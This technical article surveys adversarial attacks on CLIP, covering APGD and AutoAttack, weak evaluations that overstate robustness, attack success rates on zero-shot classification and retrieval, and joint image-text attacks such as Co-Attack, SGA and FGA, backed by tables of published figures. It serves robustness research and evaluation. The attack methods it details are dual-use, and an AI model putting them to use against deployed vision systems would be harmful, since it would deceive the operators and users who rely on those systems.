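Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size as it runs. The first step is twice the budget, large enough to move a colour value across its whole allowed range. APGD then checks progress at set points, which are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if neither the best result nor the step size has changed since then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image found so far. Each update also carries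 over part of the previous one, which smooths the path. The user sets only the total number of steps.

Croce and Hein also found that cross-entropy can fail when a model gives the right class a probability very close to 1. Both parts of the gradient then almost vanish, and the computer may round them to zero, so the attack stops changing the pixels. They showed this with an image classifier for which almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective, although it changed none of the classifier's answers.

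CLIP's small temperature enlarges its scores in a similar way, though ordinary CLIP should seldom have this problem. At a temperature of 0.01, a candidate that scores 0.1 above the only other candidate gets a probability of about 99.995%, which still leaves a usable gradient at standard numerical precision. A defence that enlarges the scores further could make PGD fail without making CLIP harder to fool.

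To avoid the problem, Croce and Hein proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The denominator of DLR is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 with the first class correct, DLR is $-0.03/0.05=-0.6$, and it stays at $-0.6$ if every score is multiplied by 100. It becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. In tests on 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

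AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered images.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack is a useful check on the others because it can still work when a defence has made the gradients useless.

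### Weak attacks and false robustness

A successful attack proves that the model can fail within the budget, but an attack may fail only because the search missed a perturbation that would have worked. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and measured ASR is a lower limit.

Reported robust accuracy can be much too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models that earlier papers had presented as robust. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%.

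The same problem affects CLIP. Lu, Tao and colleagues compared the original CLIP with versions whose image encoders they had adversarially fine-tuned by three published methods, called FARE, TeCoA and PMG-AFT. The table gives average accuracy over 16 classification datasets, with a budget of 1/255:

| Image encoder | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.45% | 3.46% | 0.51% |
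| FARE | 53.00% | 12.81% | 2.33% |
| TeCoA | 43.83% | 29.86% | 28.74% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.72% | 31.63% | 17.88% |

Under 100 steps of PGD, PMG-AFT appears slightly more robust than TeCoA, but under AutoAttack, TeCoA is almost 11 points ahead. PGD was therefore enough to show that the original CLIP is fragile, but not to rank the defended models.

The choice of attack objective can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues tested the defence by Xing and colleagues on ImageNet at 4/255. Accuracy was 25.4% under targeted PGD, 10.2% under PGD that ignored text, 2.7% under PGD that used the correct text, and 0.3% under AutoAttack with the correct text. Testing only with targeted PGD would have overstated accuracy under the strongest of these attacks by a factor of more than 80. These attacks were all general-purpose, and one adapted to a particular defence may reduce accuracy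 further.

Any perturbation allowed at a budget of 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best possible attack at 8/255 is at least as strong on the same model and test. If the measured success rate falls as the budget grows, either the search missed a stronger attack or the test changed.

CLIP studies use the name "AutoAttack" for different tests, so the name doesn't guarantee a particular strength. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) runs only two versions of APGD, with cross-entropy and DLR losses, to save computing time. Wang and colleagues use a targeted version of APGD with 50 steps. *ATAC* uses the extended "plus" version, which combines six attacks. A partial version can be weaker than PGD. On Wang and colleagues' defence, PGD with the correct text left 34.6% accuracy, while their version of AutoAttack left 35.1%. Testers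 can avoid relying on a weaker attack by running several on each image and counting the image as robust only if all of them fail.

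## How often does image-only noise defeat zero-shot classification?

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can make it mislabel almost any image. With a budget of 1/255, which lets each colour value change by at most one step, published attacks make undefended CLIP misclassify roughly 95% to 99% of the images it otherwise gets right. At 4/255, it misclassifies practically all of them.

A real attacker would also naturally change only the image, because the classifier's operator usually writes the class descriptions and someone who uploads an image can't edit them. An attacker who could break in and edit the descriptions could just as easily change the system's output labels.

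### Accuracy at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from one dataset, a method they named TeCoA. They found that the resistance carried over to datasets the encoder had not seen during fine-tuning. Later papers on defences kept much the same test data and list the original CLIP as a baseline, which makes them a good source of figures for CLIP without a defence.

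Nie and colleagues sort the usual sixteen datasets into general objects (such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10), fine-grained categories (such as pet breeds and car models), scenes, and specialised domains (such as satellite images and tissue samples). Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after the attack, except in the last column, which gives the minimum ASR calculated from the sixteen-dataset average.

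| Budget | Encoder and attack | Source | ImageNet | 16-dataset average | ASR, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | ViT-B/16, 10-step PGD | Wang and colleagues | 63.9% → 0.0% | 63.6% → 1.0% | 98.4% |
| 1/255 | probably ViT-B/32, 10-step PGD | Xing and colleagues | 59.69% → 1.15% | 61.51% → 2.70% | 95.6% |
| 1/255 | ViT-B/32, 100-step PGD | Lu and colleagues | 59.15% → 0.48% | 64.45% → 3.46% | 94.6% |
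| 1/255 | ViT-B/32, AutoAttack (two forms of APGD) | Lu and colleagues | 59.15% → 0.04% | 64.45% → 0.51% | 99.2% |
| 2/255 | ViT-B/32, 100-step PGD | Lu and colleagues | 59.15% → 0.00% | 64.45% → 0.17% | 99.7% |
| 2/255 | ViT-B/32, AutoAttack (two forms of APGD) | Lu and colleagues | 59.15% → 0.03% | 64.45% → 0.07% | 99.9% |
| 4/255 | probably ViT-B/32, 10-step PGD | Xing and colleagues | 59.69% → 0.00% | 61.51% → 0.09% | 99.9% |
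| 4/255 | ViT-B/16, 50-step PGD or APGD | Nie and colleagues | 63.9% → 0.0% | 63.6% → 0.0% | about 100% |

"Lu and colleagues" here means the 2026 study of CLIP's uncertainty, not the 2023 retrieval attack. Its sixteen datasets include TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in place of the Country211 dataset used in the other two sets, which contains photographs labelled by country. The paper reports an average of 0.00% for PGD at 2/255, but its sixteen individual figures average 0.17%. The encoder in the rows from Xing and colleagues is inferred from their clean accuracies, which are very close to those of ViT-B/32. The papers by Wang and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues share several authors and report identical figures for undefended CLIP at 1/255, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

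At the smallest of the three budgets, CLIP's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures is already down to 0.04%, or about one correct label in 2,500. A larger budget could lower it very little.

Fine-grained noise is the easiest way to fool CLIP when every pixel must stay close to its original value, but other attacks also work when that limit is removed. Nie and colleagues tested two on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. The first optimised a 32-by-32-pixel patch in a corner of the image, about 2% of the area at CLIP's usual input size, and reduced accuracy from 63.9% to 0.0%. The second adjusted only the colour curves of the whole image, much as a photo filter does, and reduced accuracy to 2.2%.

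### What remains at 1/255 is mostly a failure of the search

Some pictures survive PGD at the smallest budget, but results on STL10, a set of ten everyday object and animal classes, suggest that this is mostly because PGD misses noise that would fool CLIP. Lu and colleagues measured 97.03% accuracy without an attack and 23.64% after 100 steps of PGD at 1/255. AutoAttack at the same budget reduced accuracy to 3.18%, so such noise existed for most of the pictures that survived PGD.

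The step size may be part of the reason. Their PGD changes each pixel value by 1/255 per step, the full distance allowed at this budget. Most values can therefore only move between the original and the two extremes, so a hundred of these steps won't necessarily find a better perturbation than ten smaller ones.

Whether noise is added before or after images are enlarged may also explain why CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.74% after ten steps in the tests by Xing and colleagues but 9.57% after a hundred steps in those by Lu and colleagues. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and CLIP needs them enlarged to 224 by 224. An attacker who adds noise before enlargement controls 3,072 values instead of 150,528, and the enlargement smooths the noise into the coarse kind of pattern that CLIP resists best. Xing and colleagues did find that preprocessing makes a large difference for fine-tuned models on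 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10.

A sophisticated attack can fail in the same way. Lu and colleagues also ran CAA and A³, two attacks they describe as strong and adaptive, at 2/255. On STL10, undefended CLIP kept 28.99% accuracy under CAA and 30.70% under A³, compared with 0.45% under plain PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A tester who had used only A³ would have reported an ASR of about 68% for a model that AutoAttack defeats on every image.

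### Which datasets and class lists are easier to attack?

Datasets differ only when the attack is fairly weak, because a strong attack reduces accuracy to near zero on all of them. The differences still show how much work an attacker has to do. The figures below are for 10-step PGD at 1/255, with the minimum ASR in brackets.

| Dataset | Classes | ViT-B/16 (Wang and colleagues) | Probably ViT-B/32 (Xing and colleagues) |
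|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, objects | 101 | 83.5% → 1.3% (98.4%) | 85.66% → 14.67% (82.9%) |
| Caltech-256, objects | 256 | 83.5% → 1.5% (98.2%) | 81.72% → 8.47% (89.6%) |
| STL10, objects and animals | 10 | 97.5% → 4.8% (95.1%) | 96.40% → 11.0% (88.6%) |
| DTD, textures | 47 | 42.3% → 0.1% (99.8%) | 40.64% → 2.98% (92.7%) |
| Food-101, dishes | 101 | 84.8% → 0.0% (100%) | 83.88% → 0.70% (99.2%) |
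| Oxford Pets, breeds | 37 | 88.9% → 0.0% (100%) | 87.44% → 1.04% (98.8%) |
| Stanford Cars, car models | 196 | 65.2% → 0.0% (100%) | 52.02% → 0.02% (over 99.9%) |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 10 | 42.9% → 0.0% (100%) | 42.59% → 0.03% (99.9%) |
| PCAM, tissue samples | 2 | 48.4% → 7.4% (84.7%) | 52.02% → 0.08% (99.8%) |

Caltech-101 and Food-101 are the most useful datasets to compare because they have the same number of classes and CLIP labels them about equally well without an attack. In tests by Xing and colleagues, about one in six correct labels survived the attack on Caltech-101, but fewer than one in a hundred did on Food-101. Caltech-101's classes are very different kinds of object, while Food-101's are all dishes, so a picture of one dish starts close to the descriptions of several others. Datasets of pet breeds and car models follow the same pattern.

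Similar class descriptions help the attacker because CLIP's lead for the right one tends to be smaller, even though their closeness makes a lead of a given size harder to erase. To erase a lead of $m$ between the right description $r$ and a wrong one $w$, the attacker has to move the image embedding by at least $m/\|r-w\|$ in the direction that separates them. As an illustration, suppose two unrelated classes have a description similarity of 0.7 and the right one leads by 0.03. The required move is $0.03/0.77\approx0.039$. For two dog breeds with a description similarity of 0.9, $\|r-w\|\approx0.45$, so erasing the same lead would take a longer move, about 0.067. But if the lead between the breeds is only 0.01, the required move falls to 0.022.

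The number of classes seems to matter less. A longer list gives the attacker more wrong answers to choose from, and CLIP is easier to fool on Caltech-256 than on Caltech-101 in one of the two columns, but there is hardly any difference in the other. CLIP shows no resistance on EuroSAT, which has only ten classes, as STL10 does. Lu and colleagues found that CLIP is most uncertain on EuroSAT and PCAM even before an attack, which they attribute to overlapping classes and to images far from CLIP's training data. Thin margins again seem to explain the results better than the number of classes. DTD fits this explanation less well, since CLIP labels textures badly but keeps more of its correct answers under attack than it does on dishes or pets.

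None of these pairs isolates a single cause, because the datasets also differ in image size and content.

On PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, CLIP's 48.4% accuracy without an attack is no better than chance. The 7.4% of samples that ViT-B/16 still classifies correctly under attack are therefore lucky guesses. They contribute nearly half of that encoder's average accuracy under attack, which falls from 1.0% to about 0.6% when only the other fifteen datasets are counted.

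### When CLIP may give several labels

The noise budget makes a clearer difference when CLIP names several things in one picture. Lu and colleagues tested this on MSCOCO, whose photographs usually contain more than one kind of object. Without an attack, 45.33% of the three labels that CLIP (ViT-B/32) ranked highest for each picture were correct.

| Budget | After a 100-step CW attack | After a 100-step joint PGD attack |
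|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 25.21% | 40.43% |
| 2/255 | 10.07% | 27.85% |
| 4/255 | 3.84% | 15.55% |

The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, which targets the gap between the scores of right and wrong labels, removed less than half of the correct labels at 1/255. In ordinary classification, the same budget removes nearly all of them. A plausible reason for the difference is that the attacker has to push several correct labels out of the top three at once, much as an attacker in text retrieval has to push down all five correct captions.

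The CW column is the better guide to how fragile the original CLIP is, because the CW attack was clearly stronger against it than the joint PGD attack. Lu and colleagues had introduced joint PGD as the stronger test because it raises the error on all the labels together.

### Do larger or different encoders resist better?

Larger encoders classify clean images more accurately but are hardly more resistant to attacks. The table gives averages over sixteen datasets at 1/255. The PGD averages for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 weight the four group results from Nie and colleagues by the number of datasets in each group.

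| Encoder | Attack | Clean | Attacked | ASR, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 10-step PGD | 60.5% | 3.3% | 94.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10-step PGD | 63.6% | 1.0% | 98.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 10-step PGD | 69.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | AutoAttack | 64.45% | 0.51% | 99.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack | 63.72% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| SLIP, ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack | 46.03% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The number after the slash is the width of the image patches in pixels, and L marks a larger network than B. ViT-B/32 keeps slightly more accuracy under PGD than ViT-L/14, but almost all of the difference comes from the four specialised datasets, where Nie and colleagues report 6.6% for ViT-B/32 and 0.3% for ViT-L/14. On the other twelve datasets, the two encoders average 2.2% and 2.1%. The 6.6% may not reflect the encoder itself, since Xing and colleagues measured an average of only 0.8% on the same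 four datasets with what appears to be the same model.

The AutoAttack rows come from Lu and colleagues, and one of them needs a correction. Their encoder comparison lists ViT-B/32 at 5.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would make it far more robust than ViT-B/16, but their main results list 0.51% for the same model, attack and budget. The 5.58% was probably copied from the wrong row, because the per-dataset figures behind it, in another of their tables, are identical to those for the A³ attack at 2/255. With 0.51%, the gap between the two encoders nearly disappears.

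SLIP is a relative of CLIP that is also trained on images without captions, using a self-supervised objective. Its accuracy still fell to 0.02%.

The encoders also share a sensitivity to faint patterns, which persists in bigger networks trained in the same way. Nie and colleagues analyzed the gradient that an attacker follows on ImageNet and found that between 89% and 90% of its energy lay in medium and fine detail for ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The share was almost 95% for the version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger pictures, which is the one used in LLaVA.

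### Is CLIP weaker than an ordinary classifier?

CLIP is known for robustness mainly because it handles natural changes well, such as sketches or unusual camera angles. That robustness does not extend to deliberate noise. Wang, Jia and colleagues concluded in their 2024 benchmark that CLIP is less robust than supervised ImageNet models, particularly under adversarial attack and synthetic distortions.

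How far a robustness ranking of CLIP against other classifiers can be trusted depends on the attack. A white-box attack at 4/255 already reduces CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 0.0%, so it cannot show that another classifier is weaker. A weaker classifier can score below CLIP only at smaller budgets, under less thorough attacks, or with noise computed on another model. Results with noise from another model depend on how similar the two networks are as well as how robust the attacked model is. Noise computed on one supervised classifier may fool other supervised classifiers more readily than CLIP because they are more similar to the source model, even if CLIP is no more robust. A fair test would attack each model through its own gradients, with the same objective, number of steps and image size, and would measure success only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The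 budgets would need to be small enough that both models keep some accuracy.

Xing and colleagues made a narrower comparison that avoids most of these problems because it holds the network fixed. They gave CLIP ordinary supervised training on clean TinyImageNet images, then attacked it with 10-step PGD at 1/255. The training raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet from 57.64% to 77.06%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 0.19% to 2.19%, so the minimum ASR fell from 99.7% to 97.2%. On the sixteen other datasets, accuracy under attack rose only from 2.70% to 2.91%. CLIP was almost as easy to fool after training on labelled examples, so its weakness is not a side effect of labelling classes it has never trained on.

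### The wrong answers look confident

Lu and colleagues found that on most of the sixteen datasets, CLIP was less uncertain about attacked pictures than about clean ones. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of CLIP's class probabilities, which is high when CLIP spreads its probability over many classes and low when it favours one. The result held for PGD, CW and AutoAttack. An operator therefore could not reliably catch attacked pictures by rejecting those that CLIP is unsure about.

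PGD keeps raising the error after the label changes, until it runs out of steps, so the image ends up with a high confidence score for a wrong class. A filter that rejects low-confidence predictions would then discard more clean images than adversarial ones.

Adding random noise to attacked pictures also does little to restore the correct labels. When Xing and colleagues added random noise of up to 4/255 to pictures that PGD had altered by at most 1/255, average accuracy rose only from 2.70% to 3.86%. Small random noise moved the embeddings of attacked pictures less than those of clean ones.

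### Would different class descriptions protect CLIP?

In classification, the operator chooses the wording of the text prompts. "A photo of a dog" and "a dog, a type of pet" describe the same class but have different embeddings, so noise computed for one might fail against the other. Xing and colleagues cite two groups who studied this in 2024. Li, Guan and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt strongly affects both attacks and defences. Zhang, Ma and colleagues considered an attacker who has the model but does not know the operator's prompts.

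Keeping the class descriptions secret offers little protection. Most operators use a standard template that an attacker can guess, and an attack does not need text at all. On ImageNet at 4/255, the attack that ignored text was about as effective as those that used the right descriptions. Because its noise is computed without any description, there is no obvious reason to expect that rewording the classes would stop it.

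Prompt wording may matter more when the noise budget is small. In the 2026 experiment with six animal classes, noise computed for one template often failed to lower the image's score against more detailed descriptions. But an attacker can compute noise for several wordings at once.

In *Mutual-Modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024) prepare image noise against changing prompts. They first compute noise that breaks the match between a picture and its description in CLIP. They then adjust the prompt to restore the match, recompute the noise against the adjusted prompt, and repeat. The prompt changes act as a defence that the noise has to overcome. They designed the method to make the noise work on other networks, and the attacker still delivers only an altered picture. For an operator who varies prompts as a defence, this means an attacker can prepare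 for that variation in advance.

Choosing different classes should help more than rewording the same ones, because it can widen the gap between the correct label's score and the runner-up's. For example, an operator who only needs to tell food from furniture can use those two classes instead of listing a hundred dishes. But AutoAttack at 1/255 overturned at least 96.7% of CLIP's correct labels on STL10, which has ten fairly distinct classes and a clean accuracy of 97%.

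## How often does image-only noise defeat retrieval when the attacker has the model, and what does changing the text add?

With CLIP's weights and a noise budget of 2/255, an attacker can change only the images and still defeat practically every search that CLIP would otherwise get right. The attacker has to use text to guide the noise, because noise computed without text defeats only about 70% to 80% of those searches on Flickr30K. Zhang and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, who introduced the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) in 2023, got higher rates by also changing the captions, and both groups concluded that attacking images and text together is stronger. But most of their improvement remains when testers restore the original captions.

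### How BERT-Attack changes a word

The retrieval studies alter text with a method from *BERT-ATTACK* (2020). It relies on BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words, to propose replacements. On CLIP the method has three steps, as Ren and colleagues describe it:

1. The attacker replaces each word of the caption in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and measures how far CLIP's text embedding moves. The word whose removal moves it most becomes the target.
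2. BERT proposes ten replacements for that word.
3. The attacker tries each replacement in the caption and keeps the most damaging one.

For a twelve-word caption this means running the text encoder on about 22 altered captions, instead of on all 120 that one substitution allows.

In the second step, BERT receives the complete sentence, including the target word. *BERT-ATTACK* keeps the word visible because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", BERT may just as well suggest "dog". BERT also fails to separate synonyms from antonyms, so the original method uses a dictionary to filter out antonyms in some classification tasks. The original method keeps replacing words until the victim model makes a mistake, whereas the retrieval studies replace only one word.

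The studies define "most damaging" differently. Zhang's group keeps the word that moves the caption's embedding furthest, regardless of the image. Lu's group keeps the word that makes the caption least similar to the image. Ren and colleagues object that even in Lu's method, the first step ignores the image. In a caption about a dog playing with a ball "under the guidance of owner", the word that matters most to the sentence may have little to do with the image.

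Published text-only rates are therefore lower bounds on what changing one word can do. But taking the image into account when choosing the replacement raised the text-only ASR on CLIP-ViT only slightly, from 28.34% to 31.78% for text retrieval and from 38.89% to 39.43% for image retrieval.

### Why two attacks can cancel each other

The simplest joint attack runs PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the caption independently. Zhang and colleagues call this the "vanilla" attack, and later papers call it Sep-Attack, for "separate".

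Zhang's group warns that changing the picture and the text independently can do less harm than changing only one of them, which they write as "1+1<1". They give an example from visual entailment, a task in which a model decides whether a picture supports a sentence. Noise on the picture alone changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but when they also changed the sentence independently, ALBEF gave the right answer again.

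A little algebra shows how this can happen in CLIP. Write $v$ for the image embedding and $r$ for the embedding of its correct caption, both of length 1. If the image attack shifts $v$ by $a$ and the text attack shifts $r$ by $b$, the new score is about

$$(v+a)\cdot(r+b)=v\cdot r+a\cdot r+v\cdot b+a\cdot b.$$

The second and third terms are the effects of each attack alone. The last term depends on whether the two embeddings moved in similar directions. Suppose the pair starts with a score of 0.30, and each attack alone lowers the score by 0.04 and moves its embedding by a distance of 0.3. If the shifts are at right angles, the last term is zero and the score falls to 0.22. If they point the same way, the last term adds 0.09 and the score ends at 0.31, slightly higher than before the attack. If they point in opposite directions, the last term subtracts 0.09 and the score falls to 0.13.

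Co-Attack, the method Zhang's group proposed, avoids the first kind of accident by changing the caption first and then computing noise to suit the changed caption $t'$. For CLIP the noise maximises

$$D\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x+\delta),g(t')\big),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $\alpha$ is 3. The first part is the text-free objective, which moves the image embedding away from its clean value. The second moves it away from the changed caption. Once $b$ is fixed, the only parts of the score that the image attacker can still influence are $a\cdot r+a\cdot b$, which equal $a\cdot(r+b)$. Moving away from the changed caption lowers exactly this quantity, at least when the attacker measures distance by the dot product.

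On a visual entailment dataset, Zhang's group measured the angle between the image shift and the text shift and found that Co-Attack made it larger. They also varied $\alpha$, the weight given to the caption, from 0 to 5 on MSCOCO. Any positive value made the attack stronger than $\alpha=0$, which leaves the caption out, and values of 1 or more gave similar results.

In an image-only attack, the caption doesn't change, so $b$ is zero and the two shifts can't conflict. The attacker can still use the second part of the objective, with the original caption in place of the changed one.

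### Success rates by changed input

SGA follows the same order as Co-Attack but pushes the image away from all its captions at once, then changes the captions again based on the attacked image. The table gives the white-box ASR in percent at R@1, with text retrieval first and image retrieval second. All the attacks had a pixel budget of 2/255 and could change one word per caption.

| Model and dataset | Source | Image only (PGD) | Text only (BERT-Attack) | Both, separately | Both, Co-Attack | Both, SGA |
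|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT, Flickr30K | Lu and colleagues | 70.92 / 78.61 | 28.34 / 39.08 | 79.75 / 86.79 | 93.25 / 95.86 | 99.08 / 98.94 |
| CLIP-CNN, Flickr30K | Lu and colleagues | 86.46 / 92.25 | 30.40 / 40.10 | 91.44 / 95.44 | 94.76 / 96.89 | 99.24 / 99.49 |
| CLIP-ViT, MSCOCO | Ren and colleagues | 83.86 / 86.62 | 55.13 / 57.79 | 91.68 / 94.02 | 97.86 / 98.22 | 99.77 / 99.79 |
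| CLIP-CNN, MSCOCO | Ren and colleagues | 89.25 / 74.74 | 54.56 / 60.74 | 95.50 / 97.47 | 96.57 / 98.39 | 99.63 / 99.82 |

In every row, image noise does far more damage than changing a word. The original 2022 results for CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K, divided by clean recall, show the same order: about 24% and 34% for text alone, 69% and 70% for images alone, 78% and 82% for the separate attack, and 90% and 94% for Co-Attack.

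The MSCOCO rows need some care because Lu and colleagues also ran PGD on CLIP-ViT, with the same stated settings, and measured only 54.79% and 66.85%. These later figures are probably the better guide, because the 2022 results convert to about 79% for both tasks. The two groups' results differ by less than a point on Co-Attack and SGA, so the disagreement matters mainly for the weaker attacks.

### Is the separate attack just two chances to succeed?

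None of these papers makes the following calculation, but it helps to explain where the joint attacks get their strength. Suppose that the image attack and the text attack succeed independently of each other, with rates $p_I$ and $p_T$, and that a search fails whenever at least one of them would have defeated it. The combined rate is then

$$1-(1-p_I)(1-p_T).$$

For text retrieval on CLIP-ViT with Flickr30K, this is $1-0.2908\times0.7166$, or 79.2%. The separate attack achieved 79.75%. The other rows give:

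| Model and dataset | TR, calculated | TR, measured | IR, calculated | IR, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT, Flickr30K | 79.2% | 79.75% | 87.0% | 86.79% |
| CLIP-CNN, Flickr30K | 90.6% | 91.44% | 95.4% | 95.44% |
| CLIP-ViT, MSCOCO | 92.8% | 91.68% | 94.4% | 94.02% |
| CLIP-CNN, MSCOCO | 95.1% | 95.50% | 90.1% | 97.47% |

Seven of the eight calculated rates are within about one percentage point of the measured ones. The exception, image retrieval on CLIP-CNN with MSCOCO, uses a PGD figure of 74.74% that is probably a misprint. Ren and colleagues report 84.25% for the same attack at R@10, where it should succeed less often. If the true figure were 94.74%, the calculated rate would be 97.9%, close to the measured 97.47%.

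The match doesn't prove that the two attacks are independent. Searches where CLIP scores the correct result only slightly above the others are likely to fail under either attack, which makes the combined rate lower than the calculated rate. But the two drops in score add up, so together the attacks can cause a search to fail when neither would alone, which raises the combined rate. At R@1 these effects seem to roughly cancel out.

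For CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K at R@10, the separate attack achieved 53.76% for text retrieval, against a calculated 46.2%, and 67.84% for image retrieval, against a calculated 60.0%. Pushing a match out of the top ten takes a larger drop, so adding two moderate drops helps more. The "1+1<1" cancellation evidently affects individual searches without weakening the joint attack overall.

In the first row of the results, Co-Attack beats the separate attack by 13.5 points for text retrieval and 9.1 for image retrieval, with the same pixel budget and number of changed words. When tested with clean images, its changed captions gave attack success rates of 28.34% and 38.89%, almost identical to those of plain BERT-Attack, so the improvement must come from the noise or from how well the noise fits the changed captions.

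### How much of the gain needs changed text?

Lu and colleagues tested the effects of the image and text changes separately. They computed both changes as usual but gave CLIP only one of them, leaving the other input unchanged. The figures are again for CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K at R@1, with text retrieval listed first.

| Method | Only the image changed | Only the text changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
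| PGD and BERT-Attack, separately | 70.92% / 78.61% | 28.34% / 39.08% | 79.75% / 86.79% |
| Co-Attack | 87.73% / 91.72% | 28.34% / 38.89% | 93.25% / 95.86% |
| SGA | 94.11% / 95.91% | 31.78% / 39.43% | 99.08% / 98.94% |

Co-Attack's image noise alone does more damage than the separate attack does when it changes both image and text. In text retrieval, Co-Attack beats text-free PGD by 22.3 points, and 16.8 of those points, about three quarters, remain when the captions are left unchanged. The share is about the same in image retrieval. For SGA, it is 82% in text retrieval and 85% in image retrieval.

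This split depends on which change comes first, though better noise contributes more in either order. For an attacker who starts with text-free noise, changing the captions first adds 8.8 points, and better noise then adds 13.5. Improving the noise first adds 16.8 points, and changing the captions then adds 5.5.

Changing the text adds more at R@10 than at R@1. At R@10, adding the changed captions to the changed images raises SGA's ASR from 83.64% to 95.22% for text retrieval and from 85.98% to 96.03% for image retrieval. At R@1, the increases are only 5 and 3 points, respectively.

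Even these figures probably overstate the need for changed text. Both methods compute the noise against the changed captions, so it is not quite optimized for a test with the original captions. A fairer image-only attack would compute the noise against the original captions.

### Image noise aimed at the original captions

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested such an attack. Their Feature Guidance Attack (FGA) treats every caption in the collection as a class and applies cross-entropy, as an attacker would in classification. If the collection has $m$ captions and the set $Y$ holds the $n$ correct ones for the image, the noise raises

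$$L_{\mathrm{FGA}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in Y}\log\frac{e^{f(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{f(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_j)}}.$$

This pushes the image away from all its correct captions with equal weight and towards whichever wrong captions are already closest. Zheng's group checked the second effect in CIFAR-10 classification. As expected, attacked images mostly received the label that CLIP had ranked second for the clean image.

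The figures below are recall (R@1) after the attack, not attack success rate (ASR), so lower figures mean a stronger attack. All the attacks targeted CLIP-ViT with ten steps and a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | Inputs changed | Text used as guidance for the noise | Flickr30K, TR / IR | MSCOCO, TR / IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | – | 81.5% / 62.08% | 52.42% / 33.02% |
| Text-free PGD | image | none | 25.6% / 19.84% | 10.84% / 6.76% |
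| Separate attack | both | none | 17.2% / 11.14% | 5.8% / 3.21% |
| FGA | image | 80 MSCOCO category names | 16.6% / 11.54% | 5.02% / 2.76% |
| FGA | image | 1,000 ImageNet class names | 11.5% / 7.64% | 3.54% / 2.25% |
| Co-Attack | both | a changed caption | 7.3% / 4.18% | 1.6% / 0.94% |
| FGA | image | all the test captions | 0.0% / 0.14% | 0.06% / 0.024% |

Image noise alone, guided by the original captions, defeated every text search on Flickr30K and all but seven of the 5,000 image searches. The ASR was 100% for text retrieval and at least 99.8% for image retrieval, higher than SGA achieved by changing both the images and the text. R@10 also fell to 1.6% for text retrieval and 0.96% for image retrieval, so the ASR by that measure was at least 98.4% and 99.0%, respectively.

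Changing the captions as well can add almost nothing at this point. A joint version of FGA, which Zheng and colleagues adapted to work on other models, left R@1 at 0.5% and 0.18% on Flickr30K, making it no more effective than the image-only version.

Good guidance also reduces the number of steps an attack needs. A single step of FGA left recall at 27.5% and 17.72% on Flickr30K, about the same as ten steps of text-free PGD. Guidance helps in classification too. On ImageNet, text-free noise at 2/255 left CLIP with 15.29% accuracy, while FGA left it with 0.004%.

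*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports similar damage from image-only PGD at 2/255. CLIP-ViT's R@1 on Flickr30K fell from 82.60% to 0.30% for text retrieval and from 62.08% to 0.16% for image retrieval. On MSCOCO it fell to 0.10% and 0.04%. SigLIP, a newer two-encoder model, was nearly as fragile, with R@1 on Flickr30K falling from 88.30% to 1.00% for text retrieval and from 74.00% to 0.44% for image retrieval. CoCa, with a larger ViT-L/14 encoder, kept 6.90% and 3.94%.

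### What the attacker has to know

The strongest version of FGA needs every caption in the collection, which few outsiders would have. Text-free PGD needs only the picture, and Co-Attack needs one caption. Differences in their results therefore partly reflect how much the attacker knows.

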